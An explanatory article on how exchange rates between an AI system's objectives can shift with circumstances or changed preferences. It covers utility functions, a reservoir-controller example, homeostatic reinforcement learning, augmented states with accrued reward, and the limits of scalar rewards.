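# Trade-offs that shift with circumstances and preferences that change: two reasons an objective's exchange rates move

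## Objectives, utility functions and exchange rates

Most practical decisions involve several aims that compete for the same resources. A dam operator wants electricity, water for farms and towns, and protection from floods, but releasing water to help one aim often hurts another. When people build an AI system to make such decisions, someone has to settle how much of one aim it may give up for more of another. The aims are the system's objectives, and its designer is the person or body whose preferences it should serve. The exchange rate between two objectives is the amount of one that the designer would give up for one more unit of the other.

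The exchange rate between two objectives can change over time. A designer who would trade water for electricity one for one in spring may refuse the same trade in autumn. The reservoir may be lower, so that each remaining unit of water matters more even though the designer's preferences haven't changed. Or the preferences themselves may have changed, so that the designer would now judge even the spring reservoir differently. The system needs a different repair in each case, and telling the cases apart takes some vocabulary, mostly from economics.

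### Utility functions and indifference curves

A utility function assigns a number to each combination of objectives, with higher numbers for the combinations the designer prefers. CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, builds one for an imaginary worker, Karim, who cares only about free time and money to spend. Karim starts with 15 hours of free time a day and €540. He says he would give up €94 for one more hour, so he is indifferent between his starting point and a combination of 16 hours and €446. Asking him again from each new combination gives 17 hours and €376, then 18 and €323, 19 and €282, and 20 and €250. A line through these points is an indifference curve, along which every combination gives Karim the same utility. Francis Edgeworth worked out the mathematics of such curves in 1881, and Vilfredo Pareto drew them in 1906.

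Karim's answers shrink along the curve, from €94 for the first extra hour to €32 for the last, because free time becomes plentiful as money becomes scarce. Each answer is an exchange rate, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. It equals the slope of the indifference curve, written as a positive number, and has a value only at a particular combination of the two goods. *Axioms of Consumer Preference and the Theory of Choice* (Autor, 2016) illustrates this with a student who is short of sleep and would give up 20 points on a problem set for one more hour in bed. The same student, choosing between eight and nine hours of sleep, might give up the ninth hour for 5 points.

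Calculus gives the rate directly from the utility function. The marginal utility of an objective is the extra utility that a small extra amount of it brings, per unit. Suppose Karim gains a little free time, Δt, and loses a little spending, so that the change Δc is negative. His utility changes by about

(marginal utility of free time) × Δt + (marginal utility of spending) × Δc.

If he stays on the same indifference curve, this sum is zero. Rearranging it gives

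exchange rate = −Δc/Δt = (marginal utility of free time) / (marginal utility of spending).

The function behind Karim's curve is u = (t − 6)²(c − 45), where t is hours of free time and c is euros of spending. The numbers 6 and 45 are subsistence levels, and the function applies only above them. The marginal utility of free time is 2(t − 6)(c − 45) and that of spending is (t − 6)², so the exchange rate is 2(c − 45)/(t − 6) euros per hour. At 15 hours and €540, the rate is €110 per hour for a very small increase in free time. Karim's own answer of €94 is lower because it covers a whole extra hour, and the rate falls as he gains free time and gives up spending.

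### Relabelling the utility numbers

Karim's utility function has the value 40,100 at 16 hours and €446, but that number doesn't measure anything about him. CORE Econ points out that multiplying the whole function by 23 would produce the same indifference curves, and so would many other transformations.

Replacing every utility number u with g(u), where g is any increasing function, keeps the order of the combinations the same, since g turns higher numbers into higher numbers. As Autor shows, the exchange rates stay the same too. By the chain rule, the relabelling multiplies the marginal utility of each objective by the same factor, g′(u), which cancels when one marginal utility is divided by the other. For example, the natural logarithm turns Karim's function into 2 ln(t − 6) + ln(c − 45). The marginal utilities are then 2/(t − 6) and 1/(c − 45), and their ratio is still 2(c − 45)/(t − 6).

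The exchange rates therefore describe the preferences, and the utility numbers only label the combinations in order of preference. If two designers want more of both objectives and have the same exchange rate at every combination, they rank all combinations the same way, even if their utility numbers differ. If their rates differ at some combination, one of them would accept a small trade from that combination that the other would refuse. Likewise, if one designer's utility formula changes over time but the exchange rates stay the same, the designer's preferences have not changed.

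This freedom to relabel holds for outcomes that are certain. A designer may also have to compare gambles, such as a reservoir that is certain to be half full against one with an even chance of being full or empty. If the designer ranks gambles by their average utility, the curvature of the function matters. Only multiplying utility by a positive constant and adding another constant is then guaranteed to preserve the ranking. Both kinds of relabelling leave the exchange rates between certain outcomes unchanged.

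### The rate the designer accepts and the rate the world offers

Karim earns €30 an hour, so each extra hour of free time costs him €30 of spending, however much he would have been willing to pay. This is the offered rate, the amount of one objective a person can actually get by giving up a unit of another. Economists call it the marginal rate of transformation, and CORE Econ contrasts the trade-off Karim is willing to make with the one his circumstances constrain him to make.

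The table sets the two rates side by side at four combinations that Karim can afford on his wage.

| Free time (hours) | Spending (€) | Rate Karim accepts (€ per hour) | Rate on offer (€ per hour) | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 435 | 223 | 30 | takes more free time |
| 12 | 360 | 105 | 30 | takes more free time |
| 17 | 210 | 30 | 30 | stays |
| 21.9 | 63 | 2 | 30 | works more |

With 12 hours of free time, Karim would pay €105 for another hour, which costs him €30 in lost earnings, so he takes it. With 21.9 hours, he values another hour at about €2 and could earn €30 by giving one up, so he works more. He settles at 17 hours of free time and €210, where he values another hour at the €30 he could earn by working, so he can't gain by trading further.

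In a later step of CORE Econ's example, the wage rises to €45 and Karim chooses 17 hours and 20 minutes of free time and €300. The exchange rate at the point he chooses is now €45 an hour, but his utility function is the same as before. A person's choices can therefore change because of their circumstances, without any change in their preferences.

### Reinforcement learning, scalar reward and linear weighting

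Many AI systems that make repeated decisions are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by acting and observing the results. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an agent that starts with a list of possible states and a set of actions. At each step it observes the current state and receives a reward, and from these it must work out what to do. The state is everything about the situation that the model records, including the current levels of the objectives. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) sets up such a task for four dams on the Nile. The state is the amount of water stored in each reservoir and the month of the year. Once a month for 20 simulated years, the agent decides what percentage of water to release from each dam.

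The reward is usually a scalar, a single number at each step, and the agent tries to maximise its total over time. Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl*, a set of teaching notes, describes such feedback as almost universal in the field. A designer with several objectives then has to combine them into one number before training starts. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this tends to go for a reservoir with a power plant. Engineers attach a large penalty to floods, a positive reward to power output and a negative reward to each step in which farms go short of water. They train the agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and start again until the behaviour is acceptable. The dam task in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of benchmark problems, has a reward of this type, with terms for meeting the daily demand for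 water, preventing overflow and avoiding starvation. Hayes and colleagues object that tuning rewards this way leaves engineers guessing at someone else's preferences, perhaps a government's in the case of a reservoir. The alternative is to keep a separate reward for each objective. The Nile task has four: the irrigation deficits of Egypt and Sudan, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and hydropower from Ethiopia's Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. Separate rewards do not settle which of two mixed outcomes is better, so at some point someone has to supply a utility function or choose among the possible policies.

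The simplest utility function is a linear weighting, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the definition that Hayes and colleagues use, the weights are positive and sum to 1. Each weight is the marginal utility of its objective, the amount that one more unit adds to the total. With a weight p on electricity and q on water, the exchange rate is q/p units of electricity per unit of water in every state, and the indifference curves are straight lines. This is correct for some problems. Hayes and colleagues note that the utility function will typically be linear if the designer can buy and sell all the objectives on an open market, because each then has a price per unit. They also warn that doubling the reward for power will not simply double the power output. The difference between accepted and offered rates helps to explain this, because the weights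 determine which trade-offs the agent will accept, while the output also depends on what the river and the turbines can supply.

### The reservoir controller

A small example will serve from here on. A controller runs a single dam above a town and trades off two objectives: electricity supplied, e, and water kept in the reservoir, w, both in arbitrary units. The designer's utility function is

u(e, w) = ln e + a ln(w − 10), with a = 2.

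The town's supply fails when the water level falls below 10, and the function applies only above that level, as Karim's applies only above subsistence. Real dams have similar thresholds. In the Nile task of Osika and colleagues, the objective for the High Aswan Dam concerns keeping the water above the minimum needed to generate power. Because the function uses logarithms, each additional unit of electricity, or of water above 10, adds less utility than the one before. The coefficient a sets the weight of water relative to electricity, and reflects the designer's preferences, not the state of the reservoir.

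The marginal utility of water is a/(w − 10) and the marginal utility of electricity is 1/e. Dividing the one by the other gives

exchange rate = a e/(w − 10) units of electricity per unit of water.

With 20 units of electricity and 50 units of water, this is 2 × 20/40 = 1, so at the margin the designer would give up electricity for water at a rate of one to one. For a whole extra unit of water, the designer would give up only about 0.96 units of electricity, for the same reason that Karim's €94 fell short of €110.

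As with Karim, relabelling doesn't change the exchange rate, which is still 1. Without the logarithms, the function becomes e(w − 10)², and its value at this state is 32,000 instead of about 10.4. Two other combinations, 80 units of electricity with 30 of water and 5 of electricity with 90 of water, also have a value of 32,000, so the designer is indifferent between them and the present state.

The turbines determine the offered rate, so it does not appear in the formula. The designer would accept 1 unit of electricity per unit of released water. The controller should therefore release some water if each unit generates 1.5 units of electricity, and hold it back if each unit generates only 0.6. New turbines would change the offered rate but not the designer's utility function.

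A linear weighting that gives each objective a weight of one half would match the designer's rate at this state. But its rate would stay at 1 at every reservoir level, whereas the rate in the formula depends on the level.

Suppose the engineer asks the designer for the exchange rate again some months later, and the designer answers that they would give up two units of electricity for one more unit of water. The amounts of electricity and water may have changed while the utility function stayed the same. Or the designer's preferences may have changed, so that the coefficient a or the threshold of 10 is different.

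## How fixed preferences produce changing exchange rates

A designer who asks for two units of electricity per unit of water, where one used to be enough, may simply have a lower reservoir. With electricity held at e = 20 and a = 2, the exchange rate is

a e/(w − 10) = 40/(w − 10) units of electricity per unit of water.

The exchange rate is 1 at w = 50, 2 at w = 30 and 10 at w = 14, although the utility function is the same at all three levels. The rate would also double from 1 to 2 if the reservoir stayed at 50 and electricity rose from 20 to 40, because the designer would have more electricity to spare. An exchange rate is state-dependent if it differs between states under a single utility function, and several features of a utility function can cause this.

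### Diminishing returns and nearness to a limit

The reservoir function has diminishing returns, so each extra unit adds less than the last, and it also has a limit at 10. Without the limit, the function is u = ln e + 2 ln w and its exchange rate is 2e/w, or 40/w when e = 20. The table compares the function with and without the limit.

| Water level | Rate with diminishing returns only, 40/w | Rate with the limit as well, 40/(w − 10) |
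|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 14 | 2.9 | 10 |

As the level falls from 50 to 14, diminishing returns alone multiply the rate by about 3.6. With the lower limit of 10, the rate rises tenfold, because the usable supply falls from 40 units to 4. At 11 the rate is 40, and it grows without bound as the level approaches 10.

Close to a limit, the size of the trade matters too. At w = 14, the designer would give up 7.2 units of electricity to gain one unit of water, but would want 15.6 units in return for losing one. The rate of 10 holds only for very small trades. No amount of electricity would make up for losing all 4 usable units of water.

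Diminishing returns are easy to misread from utility numbers. In the relabelled version, e(w − 10)², the marginal utility of water is 2e(w − 10), which rises as the reservoir fills. The exchange rate still falls because the marginal utility of electricity, (w − 10)², rises proportionally faster. The test for state-dependence is therefore whether the ratio of marginal utilities changes between states.

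### Objectives that are useful only together

Some objectives are worth little without each other. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gives the textbook example of shoes, where extra right shoes bring almost no benefit to someone with one left shoe. Economists call such goods complements and often describe them with the minimum function, which takes the smaller of two numbers.

Suppose another town lies uphill from its reservoir, and pumping each unit of water to it takes half a unit of electricity. A designer who cares only about the water delivered has the utility function

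u(e, w) = min(w, 2e).

With 20 units of electricity, the pumps can lift 40 units of water. If the reservoir holds 50, an extra unit of water is useless, and the designer would give up no electricity for it. If the reservoir holds 30, the pumps need only 15 units of electricity, and the designer would give up to 5 units for even a little more water. If it holds exactly 40, adding only water or only electricity doesn't increase the amount delivered, but losing some of either reduces it, so no single exchange rate applies.

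The rate changes more abruptly here than with diminishing returns. It jumps from zero to as high as the surplus electricity allows when the level passes 40, so a designer questioned both below and above 40 could seem to have reversed their priorities.

### Set points

For some objectives, too much is as bad as too little. A reservoir that is too full may flood the valley, so a designer might prefer a level of 60 to anything above or below it. One function of this type is

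u(e, w) = ln e − (w − 60)²/400.

The marginal utility of water is (60 − w)/200 and that of electricity is 1/e. With e = 20, the exchange rate is 0.1(60 − w) units of electricity per unit of water. It is 3 at w = 30, 1 at w = 50, and zero at the set point, w = 60. Above the set point the rate is negative, even though the preferences have not changed. At w = 70 it is −1, so the designer would give up electricity to have less water.

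Bodies regulate temperature, water and salt around set points, a process that biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of animal learning on this idea. They define an animal's drive as its distance from its set points. For an animal that needs food and water, the formula is

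drive = (|food deficit|ⁿ + |water deficit|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants that set the shape. The reward from eating or drinking is the drive before minus the drive after.

If n = 4 and m = 2, an animal with a food deficit of 10 and no other deficit has a drive of 100. One unit of food reduces the drive to 81, for a reward of 19. With a food deficit of 2, the same unit reduces the drive from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. At the set point, one unit of food raises the drive from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1. If the animal has a water deficit of 10 as well as a food deficit of 10, the reward from one unit of food drops from 19 to about 12.7, because thirst now makes up part of the drive.

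The same formula implies an exchange rate of (food deficit/water deficit)ⁿ⁻¹ units of water per unit of food. With n = 4, a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 5, the animal would give up water for food at a rate of eight to one. With equal deficits, the rate would be one to one. The constant m doesn't affect this rate because taking the root scales the rewards from small amounts of food and water by the same factor. It does affect the size of each reward, including how much thirst lowers the reward from food.

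Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, when an animal discounts future rewards, the same behaviour maximises its total reward and minimises its total discounted deviation from the set points. The reward for food can therefore change while the animal's aim stays the same. Without discounting, an animal could make up for any deviation later without reducing its total reward, because that total would depend only on its starting and final conditions.

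To see whether such agents stay within safe bounds, Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 of them with one internal variable. Each agent started 30 units from the set point and moved up or down by one unit in each of 1,500 trials. The average settled at the set point, and no agent strayed more than 61 units from it. They also cite experiments in which hungrier rats worked harder for food, and evidence that a lack of calcium reduces animals' appetite for phosphorus. These findings fit the theory, but they support it less than a new prediction would, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of n and m to reproduce them.

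Salt gives a closer test, because rats avoid strong salt solutions until they run short of sodium and then drink them eagerly. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) fitted a one-variable version of the theory to a ten-minute drinking test, then simulated 14 rats choosing between sodium and potassium salts and 15 choosing between sodium and lithium salts. When short of sodium, the simulated rats, like real ones, mostly avoided potassium but drank lithium, which tastes like sodium, about as often as sodium itself.

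Duriez and colleagues next compared the model with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical that many researchers link to reward prediction error. This error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In five depleted rats, the first five of ten salt infusions had produced larger dopamine responses than the last five. The model's prediction errors fell in the same way (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷). However, this fall can't be attributed to changing need alone, because the model's prediction errors also shrink as the animal learns what to expect.

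Comparing sodium-depleted animals with animals that have enough sodium is more informative. In the model, salt becomes mildly punishing once the animal has enough, then rewarding again as its sodium runs down. Real rats with enough sodium show no dopamine response to salt, which is consistent with salt having either zero or negative value for them. The model treats depletion as part of the state, but whether satiation changes the preferences themselves is disputed.

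### Why one pair of weights fits only locally

Only a linear weighting, or a relabelled version of one, has the same exchange rate in every state.

To see why, suppose the designer wants more of both objectives and the rate is always r units of electricity per unit of water. From any starting point, gaining a little water, Δw, and losing rΔw of electricity leaves the designer indifferent. The rate is still r after the trade, so the same trade leaves them indifferent again. Repeating it in either direction traces out a straight line along which e + rw stays constant. Every combination on the line is equally good, so the utility depends only on e + rw, and must have the form

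u(e, w) = g(e + rw)

for some increasing function g.

Applying a curve to the total of two objectives does not make their exchange rate depend on the state. For example, ln(e + w) has diminishing returns to both e and w, but its exchange rate is 1 everywhere. Economists call goods with a constant exchange rate perfect substitutes, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that a simple sum is adequate only for such goods.

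The original reservoir function does not have this form, so each pair of weights matches it only at certain states. With 20 units of electricity, the matching weights on electricity and water are equal at w = 50, 1/3 and 2/3 at w = 30, and 1/11 and 10/11 at w = 14.

Equal weights are still a good guide to small trades near w = 50, but they can go badly wrong over a longer run of trades. Suppose each unit of released water generates 1.5 units of electricity, and the controller starts with 20 units of electricity and 50 of water. After it releases x units, the designer's exchange rate is

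2(20 + 1.5x)/(40 − x).

This reaches the offered rate of 1.5 when x is about 4.4. The designer would want the controller to stop there, with about 26.7 units of electricity and 45.6 of water. A controller with equal weights gains 0.75 from the electricity and loses 0.5 from the water for each unit it releases, whatever the level, so its objective gives it no reason to stop at 45.6, or even at the limit of 10.

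### Hard constraints and shadow prices

A designer may use a constraint instead of a curved utility function, telling the controller to generate as much electricity as it can without letting the reservoir fall below a fixed floor. Suppose the floor is 40 and the reservoir starts at 50. If each unit of water still generates 1.5 units of electricity, the controller releases 10 units and generates 15. Lowering the floor to 39 would let it generate 16.5. The gain from loosening a constraint by one unit is the constraint's shadow price, here 1.5 units of electricity per unit of water.

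A shadow price also depends on the state. If the turbines could take only 8 units of water that month, the reservoir would end at 42 and lowering the floor would gain nothing, so the shadow price would be zero. It becomes positive once the controller reaches the floor, even though the designer's instructions are the same. If new turbines generated 2 units of electricity per unit of water, the shadow price at the floor would rise to 2. The shadow price at the floor equals the offered rate in this example because, above the floor, the designer values only electricity.

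The designer's preferences affect the shadow price when the designer also values water above the floor. With the original reservoir function, 20 units of electricity, 50 of water and an offered rate of 1.5, the designer would choose a water level of about 45.6 without a floor, so a floor of 40 would have a shadow price of zero. A floor of 48 would stop the releases earlier, with 23 units of electricity. At that point the designer's own exchange rate is 2 × 23/38, or about 1.2. Lowering the floor slightly would add 1.5 units of electricity per unit of water released, of which about 1.2 would only make up for the lost water. The shadow price is the difference, about 0.3 units of electricity per unit of water.

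Better turbines that offered 2 units of electricity per unit of water would raise this shadow price to about 0.7. If the turbines stayed the same but the designer's preferences changed, with *a* falling from 2 to 1, it would rise to about 0.9. An engineer therefore can't infer the designer's exchange rate from a shadow price without also knowing what the turbines and the river can supply.

### Soft maximin and the BreakableBottles experiments

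The minimum function puts all the weight on whichever objective is doing worst, and a linear weighting takes no account of which one that is. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested functions that lie between the two. Their most successful one transforms each objective's value, x, and adds up the results:

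- f(x) = ln(x + 1) when x is above zero
- f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) when x is zero or below.

Gains have diminishing returns, while losses count for more and more as they grow. Suppose one objective measures performance and stands at 9, where a further unit adds about 0.1 to the overall score. A second objective penalises harmful side effects and stands at 0, where a further unit adds 1. The exchange rate is then 10 units of performance per unit of the second objective. If the second objective falls to −2, the rate rises to about 74.

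In the BreakableBottles task, an agent carries bottles along a row of squares and has to deliver two. It can hold two at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on a square along the way, and a dropped bottle breaks permanently. Smith and colleagues trained each type of agent for 5,000 attempts and repeated the training 100 times. Averaged over the learning period, agents with the split function scored 6.54, and agents with a simple sum scored 1.48. A third method, which pursues performance only after reaching a set level of the side-effect objective, scored 1.81.

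After learning ended, the best of the new functions scored about the same as the threshold method. In Sokoban, a task in which the agent can push a box irretrievably into a corner, the split function did worse even during learning, scoring −10.29 against 10.76 for the threshold method. The units also mattered. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effect penalties in BreakableBottles by 100, the split function scored −3.49 and the simple sum 6.05. Multiplying an objective by 100 moves it to a different part of the curve, so a designer has to choose the units along with the function.

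In the main experiment, the agent applied the function to its estimates of the total reward that would follow each action. When Smith and colleagues applied it to each reward separately instead, the agent lost its advantage over the threshold method in BreakableBottles. How an agent applies a nonlinear utility function can therefore matter as much as the function's shape.

The scoring also limits what the experiments can show about preferences. Each task used a fixed linear score in which one unit of the side-effect objective was worth between 10 and 50 units of performance, depending on the task. A designer whose preferences matched such a score would have a constant exchange rate. The BreakableBottles result is evidence that a curved function can help an agent make fewer mistakes while learning, but it doesn't show that the function matches anyone's preferences better than a linear one.

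### Language models on set-point tasks

Pihlakas and Kuriakose later gave similar objectives to two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In each 100-step trial, a model read a description of the current levels and chose what to consume or harvest. Each model had ten trials per task.

Both models usually kept a single set point's level near its target despite random disturbances, but when given two independent set points, each with a target of 100, they sometimes pushed one level far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly at first, then added growing amounts to the second level. By the end it was adding more than 300 units at a time, and the level finished 10,978 above the target, even though each unit above the target makes the outcome worse under a set-point utility.

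In another task, the models had to balance two objectives with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten units to divide between the objectives at each step. It began with fairly even splits but gave everything to the first objective from the eleventh step, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the utility were the sum of the logarithms of the two totals, one more unit of the second objective would by then have been worth about 7 units of the first, yet the model would have had to give up only one to get it. A hint about balance in the instructions improved the results but did not stop the failures.

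Because the models often balanced the objectives well at first, Pihlakas and Kuriakose doubt that the failures came from misunderstanding the task. They suggest that training on linear sums of rewards may have taught the models to favour one objective, and that the models may have copied their own recent actions instead of responding to the current levels. Their experiments don't test either explanation. They published the full logs but chose the reported trials to illustrate failures and gave no overall scores, so the paper shows that such failures occur in these two models, but not how often.

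## Building an agent that follows a fixed nonlinear utility

When only the situation has changed, the designer's utility function is still correct and the engineer should not change it. The agent needs the whole nonlinear function and a state that contains everything the exchange rate depends on.

For the reservoir, the exchange rate is a e/(w − 10). Suppose e is the total electricity supplied since the start of the year and w is the water level at the end of the year. At a level of 30, the designer would give up 2 units of electricity per unit of water after the controller has supplied 20 units of electricity, and 6 after it has supplied 60. A controller that observes only the current level can't distinguish these cases, so it would have to act the same way in both.

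The missing number is part of the accrued reward, the running total of what the agent has obtained so far for each objective. The augmented state combines the state of the environment with the accrued reward. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total "stock". They show that, for many nonlinear utilities, an agent with an augmented state can act optimally without remembering anything else about its past. These utilities include set points of the kind that Keramati and Gutkin studied.

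The engineer can also set a target by starting the stock at a number other than zero. If utility is highest when the stock ends at zero, starting it at −5 makes 5 the best score. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and used the stock to specify which of a range of scores it should reach.

### Utility of each episode or of the average

An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, here a year. Rainfall varies, so the totals at the end of the year vary too. The engineer can apply the utility function before or after averaging over this variation:

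- expected scalarised return = average of u(totals of each episode)
- scalarised expected return = u(average totals over all episodes).

Scalarised expected return and expected scalarised return are equal under a linear weighting but can differ widely under the reservoir function. Suppose one policy always supplies 20 units of electricity and ends the year with the reservoir level at 50, while another supplies the same amount but ends at 11 in half the years and 89 in the other half. The average level is 50 under both policies, so they have the same scalarised expected return. But the variable policy's expected scalarised return is only as high as if the level always ended at about 18.9, because a level of 11 leaves the town with one usable unit.

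According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), scalarised expected return suits a policy that the same user will run many times, with returns that add up across episodes. Expected scalarised return is better if the policy will run only a few times or if each episode matters separately. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, gives the examples of a commuter, who cares about average travel time over months, and a patient, who may have only one chance to choose a treatment. Expected scalarised return fits the dam because a full reservoir in one year does not help a town that runs out of water in another.

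Under expected scalarised return, relabelling the utility numbers can change what the agent does. With the relabelled function e(w − 10)², a gamble between levels of 11 and 89 averages 62,420, while a guaranteed level of 50 gives 32,000, so the agent would choose the gamble. Under scalarised expected return, the agent compares only average totals, and relabelling doesn't change their order.

### Why the agent needs its running totals

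Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, illustrate the value of accrued reward with a two-step task. The first step gives a reward of either (4,0) or (0,4), with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses which of the same two rewards to receive. Utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals, and the agent should maximise its expected scalarised return.

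If an agent's state includes its accrued reward, it will choose (0,4) after receiving (4,0), and (4,0) after receiving (0,4). Every episode then ends with totals of (4,4) and a utility of 4. If the state leaves out accrued reward, it is the same after either payment, so the agent balances the totals only half the time, however it chooses. The rest of the time it ends with (8,0) or (0,8), which have a utility of zero, so its average utility is 2.

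Changing the weights would not help this agent. After a reward of (4,0), more of the first objective is worthless to the designer, and after (0,4), more of the second is worthless. Any fixed pair of weights either favours the same choice every time or makes the agent indifferent, and the agent's average remains 2.

Under scalarised expected return, the uninformed agent could match the informed one by tossing a coin at the second step. Its average totals would be (4,4), with a utility of 4, although half its episodes would still have a utility of zero.

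Some tasks don't require accrued reward in the state, because the agent always reaches a given state with the same totals. Vamplew and Foale give the examples of deterministic environments and tasks that pay only on the last step. A deterministic environment qualifies, however, only if the agent can't return to a state with different totals. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. To give one ride in A and one in B, it must serve A, drive to B and serve B, so it has to take two different actions in A even though nothing in the task is random.

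### Measuring rewards after deployment

Once an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has finished learning, it no longer needs rewards, because its policy depends only on the state of the environment. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state still needs them to update its running totals, even if its policy is fixed. They report that earlier work had overlooked this requirement.

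The requirement is easy to meet in a video game or in online trading, where the same software can supply rewards during training and in use. It is harder to meet for robots that fold clothes or handle fluids, since engineers may need thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment to measure the rewards. If that equipment fails, the agent can't follow its policy properly, even if it can still observe its surroundings. For the dam, an electricity meter and a level gauge would be enough.

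Where measurement is impractical, Vamplew and Foale propose a reward model, which predicts the reward for each transition from examples recorded during training. To show the limits of this approach, they extend their task so that the agent first chooses between the random reward and a route that always leads to totals of (3,3). If the agent can observe its rewards, the random reward is better, because it leads to a utility of 4 instead of 3.

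A reward model can only predict the average of the random payment, (2,2), so its prediction doesn't show which objective is short. If engineers train the agent with real rewards and then substitute the model, the agent will choose the random payment, arrive with an accrued reward that never occurred in training, and average 2. If they train it with the model from the start, it can learn to take the certain (3,3). Engineers therefore need to know before training which rewards they will be able to measure when the agent is in use.

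### Paying out utility as a scalar reward

Standard algorithms expect a scalar reward at each step, whereas expected scalarised return depends on the totals at the end. An engineer could pay the whole utility at the last step, but the agent would have no feedback until then. The alternative is to pay the increase in utility at each step:

reward = u(totals after the step) − u(totals before the step).

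When these rewards are summed without discounting, every intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the final utility minus the starting utility. The agent can't affect the starting utility, so maximising the average sum also maximises the expected scalarised return.

In Vamplew and Foale's first task, the reward for the first step would be zero, because the smaller total is still zero. The reward for the second would be 4 if the agent balanced the totals and zero if it didn't. In the reservoir example, with 20 units of electricity, 50 of water and 1.5 units of electricity per unit released, the reward is about 0.022 for the first unit released, almost nothing for the fifth and −0.005 for the sixth. The controller therefore has a reason to stop after about 4.4 units, as the designer would want.

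As with Keramati and Gutkin's reward for food, the reward for the same action can change sign under a fixed function. The state must include the accrued reward. Otherwise, the same choice in the same state could yield a reward of 4 in one episode and zero in the next, and the agent could not predict which.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) credit Cai and colleagues (2023) with a general result of this kind. A task with several objectives and an expected scalarised return can be rewritten as a task with augmented states and a scalar reward, and the same policy is optimal in both.

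Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, use increments to control risk in tasks with one objective. Their agent tries to maximise its average return over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. An earlier method tracked the accumulated reward but rewarded the agent only at the end. Muni and colleagues instead reward each reduction in the shortfall below a threshold. An agent that is 10 units below the threshold and gains 3 receives a reward of 3, but gains above the threshold bring no reward.

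Discounting the increments would distort the result. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. Four units of utility gained at the tenth step would count for about 1.5, so the agent would prefer 3 units gained immediately. Muni and colleagues use discounting but rescale the accrued total at every step to compensate. This works because doubling both the threshold and the total doubles the shortfall, whereas logarithms don't scale in this way.

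### Where increments are not enough

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that scalar rewards based only on the current state and action can't express most multi-objective tasks. Taking accrued reward into account lets scalar rewards express more, although researchers still dispute whether a scalar reward is enough in general. Three kinds of preference need more than accrued reward.

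Under scalarised expected return, which applies the utility function to average totals, a scalar reward can't always reproduce the designer's ranking. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between (4,0) and (0,4), and utility is the smaller of the two average totals. Tossing a coin gives average totals of (2,2) and a utility of 2, while choosing either option with certainty gives a utility of 0. Under any scalar reward, the coin toss earns the average of what the two options earn, so it can't rank above both.

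Some utility functions have no best policy under this criterion. In *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez give an example with rewards of (1,0) and (0,1). Utility is 1 divided by the difference between the average totals when they differ, and zero when they are equal. It therefore grows without limit as the agent approaches an even mixture of the two rewards, but no policy achieves a maximum. They also proved that in tasks with finitely many states and actions, a continuous utility function always has a best policy from any given starting state.

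Lexicographic priorities are another difficulty. A designer might put safety strictly first, so that output matters only when two options are equally safe. No amount of output would then make up for any loss of safety, so safety and output have no finite exchange rate. Rodriguez-Soto cites Gérard Debreu's proof that no utility function can represent this ordering.

The usual argument that no utility function can give safety absolute priority over output assumes that safety varies continuously. Each level of safety would need its own non-overlapping range of utility numbers to separate higher output from lower. Each range would contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of safety than fractions, so this is impossible. If the model records safety in whole steps and output always lies between 0 and 100, adding 101 per step of safety to output ranks the options correctly.

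Objectives with different discount rates also cause trouble. In an example from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent chooses between work and play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10% per day. Adding the two objectives gives these values:

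| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day, it makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that the problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences must maximise expected utility, be indifferent between two plans whenever every objective is, and rank tomorrow's plans the same way today as they will tomorrow. The combination then needs the same discount rate as each objective in it, which is impossible if their rates differ.

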